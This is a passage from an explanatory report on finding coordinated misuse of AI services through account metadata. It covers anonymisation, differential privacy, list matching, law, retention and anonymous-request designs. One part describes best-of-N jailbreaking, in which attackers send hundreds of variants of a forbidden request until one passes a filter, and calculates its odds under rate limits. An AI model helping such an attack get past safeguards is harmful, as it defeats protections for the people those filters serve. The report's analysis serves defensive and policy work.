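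If the codes change regularly, records can be linked only within one period. In the logs behind *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), the collection software coded every four tokens of each prompt, using new random values for each trace. Researchers can therefore find repeated prompts within a trace but can't match them across traces. Changing account codes daily would defeat a blind search that needs 33 hours of data, but would also stop researchers from comparing new accounts with ones banned last month. Even then, results from Creţu and colleagues suggest that some people would still be recognisable from their habits.

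Coarser timestamps harm detection more. Rounding to the minute hides turn-taking, but accounts that act within the same hour would still match, as they did at Facebook. Removing calendar dates may not conceal them. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) studied 75 days of phone movements in Japan, published without dates, and recovered the dates by matching the rhythm of activity to weekends, public holidays and major events. An outage or a popular model's launch could reveal the dates in an AI log.

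| Protection | What happens to account linkage | What may still identify someone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed codes | almost nothing | known request times, habits, a rarely used model |
| New codes every day | links last one day | habits that continue under the new code |
| Times rounded to the minute | turn-taking disappears, shared cards remain | several known times |
| Addresses reduced to countries | shared addresses disappear | an unusual country or language |
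| Totals only | individual links disappear, surges remain | very small totals |

### A test on Google's search records

In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must anonymise its search records before sharing them with rival search engines. Google has to remove user identifiers and exact times, and delete searches containing rare names or words. Each remaining record includes the search text, the day, the language, a location and the device type. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share each combination of language, location and device type.

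*Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined 4.87 billion Irish search records that Google had treated this way. The search text, language, location and device together still made 24% of the records unique, and adding the day raised this to 44%. The rule about 1,000 users didn't prevent this because it ignores the day and the text. An AI log without prompts would have fewer unique records, since 18% of the searches were unique by their text alone.

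The researchers could also link some records without any user code. In one week, all the searches in several rare languages fell on a single day, which suggests that one traveller or a small group made them.

d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, measured how often an attacker could put a name to the records. They built profiles of 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences and races, then looked for those people's searches. Google confirmed matches for 0.094% of them, or about 93 people, at an average cost of €105 each. The researchers consider this an insignificant risk because it is below their limit of 0.47%, although one region exceeded the limit.

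These findings are compatible, because a unique record identifies a person only when somebody knows enough about them to recognise it. Even at this low rate, an attacker could identify about 430,000 of the 458 million people in the European Economic Area. The rate for the whole population could be higher or lower, since people who attend public events are unusual.

The Commission's approach would be a poor trade-off for detecting campaigns, because it removes the codes that show which records belong to the same account and still leaves some people identifiable.

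### Adding noise to totals

Totals are safer, but exact ones can still reveal a person. If a provider reports 412 accounts on a campus network, and 411 when it leaves out one department, the difference shows that the department has one user. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It requires that any published result be almost as likely without a given account's records as with them:

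$$\Pr(\text{result} \mid \text{with the account}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr(\text{result} \mid \text{without it})$$

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives more protection. At *ε* = 0.1, the account's records can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

For a simple count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution. Its standard deviation is √2/*ε*, or about 14 when *ε* is 0.1. Suppose a provider publishes how many accounts signed up each day through one hosting company, and the true number is normally 300. An analyst who wants a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary days would investigate when the published count reaches 339.

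| Extra accounts from a campaign | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 7.5% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

A surge of 1,000 accounts is obvious, but a group of five barely changes the odds. Day-to-day variation in real sign-ups would hide somewhat larger groups too.

Differential privacy protects a group of accounts less than it protects a single account. If the guarantee for one account is *ε*, the guarantee for *K* accounts together is *K* × *ε*. Forty accounts at *ε* = 0.1 have a combined value of 4, so their presence can make a result up to *e*⁴, or about 55, times more likely. This is why large campaigns show up in the results. But a person with several accounts also gets less protection than a person with one, and the provider can correct for that only if it knows which accounts belong to the same person.

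Publishing repeatedly weakens privacy in a similar way. An account signs up only once, so it affects only one day's sign-up count. If the provider published the number of active accounts every day for a month, an account active on all 30 days would have a total *ε* of 3, and *e*³ is about 20.

A differentially private result can't usefully identify the campaign's accounts. If a published list included a particular account 90% of the time, it would have to include that account at least 81% of the time even after the provider had deleted all of the account's records, so the list would have little to do with what the account did. Analysts outside the company could use the totals to notice a surge, but the provider would have to find the accounts in its own unprotected logs.

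The same approach can work for summaries of what people ask. *Urania* (2025) describes a system similar to Clio but with a formal differential privacy guarantee. It notes that Clio's protection is hard to state precisely because it depends on how well a language model removes private details. As with sign-up counts, the guarantee mainly reduces what the summaries can show about small groups.

### Comparing two companies' lists

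Two AI companies might want to know which stolen cards appear on both of their lists of banned accounts, without showing each other the rest. Private set intersection makes this possible. One common version has three steps:

1. Both companies turn each card number into a large number *h*, using the same public formula. Each then raises *h* to its own secret power, *a* or *b*, and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.
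2. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
3. They compare the final numbers. A card on both lists produces the same one, because the order of the powers doesn't matter:

$$(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a$$

Suppose *h* is 5, the secret powers are 3 and 7, and the prime is 23. Raising 5 to the third power and dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 10, and raising 10 to the seventh leaves 14. Applying the seventh power first leaves 17, and raising 17 to the third also leaves 14. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither company could feasibly recover the other's unmatched cards.

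The method still reveals the length of each list, and both companies learn from each match that they banned the same cardholder. If they compare lists every week, each also learns roughly when the other banned each matching card. A dishonest company could add a journalist's card to its list to see whether it matched. Limits on list length and audits of the entries would make that harder. The companies could also shuffle the numbers so that they learn only how many cards match, which would help them measure overlap but not ban anyone.

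The method counts only exact matches. That suits card numbers, but a device fingerprint may change whenever the browser updates and then no longer match. The method also can't correct a mistake in either list.

### Letting researchers ask questions

A company can let researchers query its records instead of releasing them. de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) built openPDS, a system that keeps phone metadata in a store controlled by the person it describes, and tried it in two field studies. Its SafeAnswers feature calculates answers to other services' questions without giving them the raw records.

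An AI provider could run a similar system on its own logs. A researcher might ask how many groups of more than 20 accounts shared a payment card in March, or submit a new detector and receive only the number of groups it found. This would preserve many more links between accounts than a public dataset, because the system could use real cards and exact times. The provider would still have to limit the answers or add noise to them, since a series of narrow questions can single out one person. Its staff would also have to check whether the groups were campaigns, so researchers would depend on the provider for the error rates.

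Anthropic's arrangement with Stanford, Oxford and METR worked somewhat like this, but it concerned what people ask Claude, not which accounts have the same controller. Chutes, by contrast, published its whole trace.

### Why better codes can't remove the conflict

Someone might use one AI account for work and another to ask about an illness, and pay for both with the same card. A person coordinating misuse might also pay for two accounts with one card. If a code replaces the card number but still links the two misuse accounts, it also links the first person's illness to their job. Any method that removes one of these links also removes the other.

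A provider could partly solve this problem by releasing links between accounts only for groups of more than 50, since few people have that many accounts. This would protect a person with two accounts and still expose a reseller with thousands. But like Facebook's minimum group size, it would miss smaller campaigns, and it would also expose students who share a campus network.

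## What do the law, retention rules and private access to AI allow?

The law in Europe and the United States generally allows an AI provider to search its own usage metadata for misuse. Providers tend to keep metadata longer than prompts, so metadata analysis matters most for customers whose prompts nobody keeps. But some services prevent the provider from learning who sent a request, which removes most of the information this analysis needs.

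### European rules for companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log entry that someone could connect to a person, including an entry stored under a code instead of a name. A company needs a legal ground to use such data. To look for fraud, it normally relies on "legitimate interest". This ground applies if the company has a real interest and needs the data for it, and if the user's rights do not outweigh that interest. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of such an interest. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, but the company has to delete the data when it no longer needs them.

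The second part affects how much a provider may read. If shared payment cards already expose a ring of free-trial accounts, the provider will struggle to justify reading their prompts as well. It has a better case for reading prompts when it investigates scams or propaganda, because metadata rarely shows what accounts are being used for.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud, finding that the role of Uber's staff in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Losing a chatbot account may not be serious enough to count, but losing an API account that a business runs on might be.

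These rules may change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would let companies develop and run AI systems without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that many companies already rely on this ground for training, though lawyers dispute it. The member states also want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). The European Parliament probably won't settle its position until February 2027, so none of this is law. The changes would make little difference to the search for fraudulent accounts, which already has a legal ground.

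Telephone companies face stricter rules under the EU's ePrivacy Directive. They must erase or anonymise traffic data when they no longer need it to carry the call, but they may keep what they need for billing. Authorised staff may also use the data to detect fraud. These rules also cover messaging apps and other services that carry messages between people. A chatbot probably falls outside them because the user is writing to a machine. It is less clear whether they cover a shared workspace where colleagues write to one another.

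One part of the directive does apply to AI companies. A website needs consent to read information from a user's device unless this is strictly necessary for the service the user asked for. The rule covers some of the device fingerprints that fraud teams use to link accounts. A provider can argue that it can't run a safe service without fingerprints, but this is easier to argue when they protect one person's login than when they track a device across forty accounts.

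### Blanket retention and access for researchers

In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an EU law that required telephone and internet companies to keep metadata about everybody. National rules have differed since then. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) cites a survey of ten countries by the European Commission and the consultancy Milieu. Companies retained the time, duration and starting location of a call in all ten countries, but the location at its end in only six.

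The EU's police and justice agencies complain that companies routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for it. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, replies that police can already get plenty of data and that too little evidence shows mandatory retention solves more crimes. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, wants any new law to implement the Court's rulings in full. The Commission had suggested it might propose a law by mid-2026, but González Vidal and Mildebrath call its prospects uncertain.

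Germany's cabinet has backed a narrower law, under which internet providers would store IP addresses for three months. This could also matter for AI logs, because an address in a log from March can be traced to a person only if the internet provider still has a record of which customer was using it then.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more tolerant of retaining IP addresses than call and location records. In 2024 it accepted general retention of IP addresses if companies store them separately from other data. In a non-binding opinion in September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, suggested extending this approach to other traffic and location data. He would require a "genuinely watertight separation" between categories of data for as long as companies hold them, according to the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).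 He thought the Belgian law at issue, meant partly to fight fraud, went too far because it lacked that separation.

The condition protects privacy by preventing account linkage. If a future law made AI companies keep cards, addresses and request times, but only in strictly separate stores, police could look up one address, but nobody could search the stored data for campaigns. The condition would not apply to data that a company keeps for its own purposes under the GDPR.

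Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved outside researchers the right to request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks such as election interference. This applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. ChatGPT's search feature passed that threshold in 2025, but API traffic would probably not be covered even after a designation. Researchers can therefore more easily ask a social platform which accounts posted a campaign's comments than ask an AI company which accounts generated them.

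### American rules for police and companies

The main US statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, covers companies that carry messages or offer the public computer storage and processing, which probably includes AI providers. A covered company may give records other than content to another private company without a court order, so two AI providers can compare lists of suspicious addresses. The company normally needs a legal demand before it gives such records to the government, though there are exceptions for emergencies and for protecting its own rights and property.

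| What the government wants | What it normally needs |
|---|---|
| Name, session times, IP addresses, card or bank account number | a subpoena, often without a judge |
| Other records, such as models used and token counts | a court order based on specific facts |
| Prompts and answers | a warrant |

The first row contains nearly everything a provider would use to link accounts. These fields have the weakest protection, but together they can reveal more about a person than many prompts do.

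Phone companies also need a customer's approval for many uses of call records, but not to fight fraud. No equivalent federal rule covers AI logs.

Under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, a search normally requires a warrant. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give those numbers to the phone company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for location. Police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's mast records without a warrant, and the Court ruled that this was a search.

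The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to much shorter periods. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to ask Google which phones had been within 150 metres. Google supplied coded records of 19 users, then more detailed ones for nine, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data, which Chatrie had agreed to let Google collect, wasn't a search. The Court disagreed, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

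Police could make the same kind of request to an AI company, for example for every account that used a certain VPN server between four and five o'clock, or every account that asked about a certain poison. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* leaves open how the law treats warrants for everyone who searched for particular terms. State courts may be less protective. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, contrasts *Chatrie* with a Pennsylvania ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

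Request times and token counts look more like dialled numbers than a record of someone's movements. Several federal appeals courts took that view of IP addresses after *Carpenter*. A single IP address is a poor guide to location, but a year of them may reveal a home, an office and a series of hotels, so the courts may have to revisit the question. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it, so it does not limit a provider that searches its own logs for its own reasons.

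### What the providers keep

The table compares the main terms at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

| Service | Prompts and answers | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard | up to 30 days in abuse logs | account, billing and usage records |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | not kept after the request | account, billing and usage records |
| Anthropic, chats a business customer deletes | removed within 30 days | flagged chats and safety scores |
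| Anthropic, chats flagged as violations | up to 2 years | safety scores, up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, most capable models | 30 days, even for zero-retention customers | flagged chats and safety scores |

OpenAI may keep abuse logs longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. Under every plan, it keeps images that appear to show child abuse. Some API features also store conversations until the customer deletes them.

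Zero data retention removes only customer content. OpenAI separately classifies account details, billing information and usage statistics that contain no content as "system data". Customers who choose to have prompts stored in Europe cannot choose where system data is stored. Tax rules often require companies to keep invoices for years. Records of who paid and how much they used the service can therefore remain long after the prompts are gone.

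Anthropic keeps safety scores for up to five years longer than the chats they describe. During those years, it may have a record that a customer broke the rules but no text to check it against. An old score is therefore a weak starting point for seed expansion, and a customer who appeals after three years can't show that the classifier mistook a novel for a real violation.

The two companies disagree about retention for their newest models. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of retention for models of the Mythos class, which include Claude Fable 5. Anthropic argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request until one works. Anthropic's staff can't normally read the stored text, and a log they can't alter records each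 time a reviewer reads it. When customers use Claude through Amazon or Google, the retained data stays with those companies.

OpenAI took the opposite approach in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts its announcement with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets software look for patterns in content that stays on the customer's own servers. In a second version, OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that call for such a system. But in the announcement, it doesn't explain whether the software could compare forty accounts that pose as separate customers, each with its own storage. Cards and addresses would still help link those accounts, because OpenAI holds that data itself.

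The companies differ less than they first appear to. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, keep the content its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would also warn a real attacker.

Metadata methods are most useful where providers don't keep prompts, but throwaway accounts are rare there. OpenAI must approve each customer for zero retention, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans never had it. The more likely problems are a stolen key or an approved company whose own users misbehave. OpenAI holds such companies responsible for their users. In both cases, a sudden change in one account's usage would probably be a better clue than links between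 accounts.

### Fighting abuse on encrypted services

Messaging services with end-to-end encryption have more experience of working without content, because they can't read what their users send. In a 2019 paper, WhatsApp said it looks at how an account registers and how fast it sends messages. A five-minute-old account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds is almost certainly automated. WhatsApp can also check whether an account ever shows the "typing" notice, which simple spam software may not imitate.

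At the time, WhatsApp was banning about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. It caught roughly a fifth of these accounts at registration, and more than three-quarters of them had no recent complaints against them. In the first half of 2025, it removed 6.8 million accounts that it linked to scam centres.

Those numbers show that behaviour can support bans on a huge scale, but they don't include a false-positive rate, and mistakes can be serious. In May 2021 WhatsApp blocked a number of journalists in Gaza, and the Associated Press reported that many of them had belonged to a group that passed on information from Hamas. Reporters join such groups to do their jobs, and a membership list doesn't distinguish them from supporters.

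In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn surveyed companies that together serve billions of people. She called a technique content-oblivious if it works without the company being able to open users' messages and files at will. More companies detected abuse through user reports, which are content-oblivious, than through any other method, but their reporting tools often left out kinds of abuse that users might encounter. In the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand*, Pfefferkorn argued that companies can find abuse on encrypted services and even prefer methods that don't need access to content.

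Child-safety groups object that this leaves out the worst material, and the survey partly supports them, because the companies strongly agreed that scanning content was the most useful way to find images of child sexual abuse. The survey also relied on companies' descriptions of their own practices and did not test how much abuse each method catches.

User reports work less well for AI than for messaging apps. If a scammer sends a WhatsApp message, the target can forward it to the company, which then reads it with the target's permission. If the scammer asks a chatbot to write the message, no one else is in that chat to report it. The target sees only the finished text and usually doesn't know which company's model wrote it. AI providers do get tips from platforms such as WhatsApp, but these arrive after the harm has started. An AI provider that stopped reading prompts would therefore have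 less evidence of misuse than WhatsApp has.

### Requests that nobody can link

The simplest way to hide metadata from a provider is to send requests through another company's server. DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, for example, passes people's questions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic under its own IP address. The model company sees neither the user's address nor an account, but the user has to trust DuckDuckGo. A standard called Oblivious HTTP reduces the need for that trust. The user's device encrypts the request so that only the AI service can read it, then sends it through a forwarding server run by someone else. That server receives the user's address but doesn't pass it on. The two operators could still identify the user if they combined their records.

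Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. Requests arrive through an outside forwarding server and carry no account name. Apple designed the computers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent its own engineers from looking inside while they run. It publishes the software for inspection, and a phone sends requests only to servers whose software is on a public list. Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp.

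Such a service must still verify that a request comes from a genuine customer. Apple does this with single-use credentials based on blind signatures, and the same method can provide prepaid credit for AI requests. Suppose a provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.

1. The customer invents a token, say 5, and a random number, say 2. The customer multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40, and sends the provider the remainder after division by 33, which is 7.
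2. The provider charges the customer's card and signs the number by raising it to its secret power. The remainder of 7⁷ after division by 33 is 28.
3. The customer divides 28 by the random number, 2, and gets 14, which is a valid signature on the original token.
4. Later the customer sends a request with the numbers 5 and 14. The provider checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, so it knows that it sold this credit, and marks the token as spent.

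The provider saw only 7 and 28 at the sale, and it sees only 5 and 14 at the request. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long and each token uses a new random number, every sale fits every request equally well, so the provider can't tell which sale a request came from. It still knows who bought credits and how many they bought.

Another technique, the rate-limiting nullifier, allows a fixed number of free requests in each period and identifies anyone who exceeds it. In the simplest version, a customer may send one request an hour. The customer has a permanent secret *s* and a new secret slope *k* for each hour, and attaches one point on this line to each request:

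$$y = s + kx$$

The value of *x* depends on the request, and a cryptographic proof shows that the point is genuine. One point reveals nothing about *s*, because a line through it can start at any value, but two points determine the line. If a customer with *s* = 12 and *k* = 5 sends two requests in an hour, with *x* = 2 and *x* = 3, the provider sees *y* = 22 and *y* = 27. It can then calculate the slope, 5, and the secret, 12, and cancel the customer's membership.

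| Design | What disappears from the provider's log | What it can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding server | the user's IP address | each account's volume if users log in, otherwise only the forwarding company's total |
| Private Cloud Compute | account, address, and the text after the answer | who gets credentials and how many, plus filters inside the server |
| Blind-signed credits | the account and card behind each request | how many credits each customer buys, plus filters on prompts |
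| Rate-limiting nullifier | the account, while the customer stays within the limit | the number of requests in each period |

Most of the detection methods in the earlier sections would fail here. Seed expansion needs a known account, and requests in the last two designs have no account attached. The timing tests need a record of which account was active at each moment. The prompts, or even their lengths, can often unintentionally show the provider that ten requests belong to one chat, but not that one person ran two chats.

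Privacy advocates have a strong argument for these designs: a record that doesn't exist can't leak, and no subpoena can reach it. Safety teams answer that a limit on quantity isn't a limit on harm, and that they can't stop a repeat offender they can't recognise. Best-of-N attacks show what a limit can and can't do. Suppose one variation in 500 gets past the filter. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

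$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^n$$

With 1,000 attempts a day, the attacker has an 86% chance of succeeding on the first day. A limit of 50 a day lowers that chance to about 10%, but the chance of success reaches 63% after ten days, and many honest programmers would find the limit unworkable. A provider that could link the attempts might stop the attacker on the first afternoon.

### Identity checks

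The companies with the most capable models have mostly moved towards knowing more about their customers. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government identity document from organisations that wanted some of its advanced models through the API, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The biometric checks in Anthropic's consumer policy followed in July 2026.

Identity verification helps safety teams because an operator who wants forty accounts needs forty people or forty convincing forgeries. A verified identity is also better evidence for linking accounts than a shared address, and it gives people whom the provider bans by mistake a way to prove who they are.

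Privacy advocates reply that identity checks create a new and more dangerous record. In 2025 attackers obtained photographs of about 70,000 Discord users' identity documents from a contractor that handled the chat platform's support requests. People without documents lose access. A dissident may reasonably decide not to ask about a sensitive subject if the question is stored with their passport, however careful the company is. Providers can delete the document after checking it, which removes some of the risk, but the account is still linked to a named person.

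A provider could check each customer's identity once and then issue blind-signed credits, so that it knows every customer is real but not which of them sent a request. This would answer much of the privacy objection and still limit how much each person can use. But an operator could pay forty people to pass the check and then spend all their credits through one program, and the provider would have no way to tell this from forty people using the service separately.
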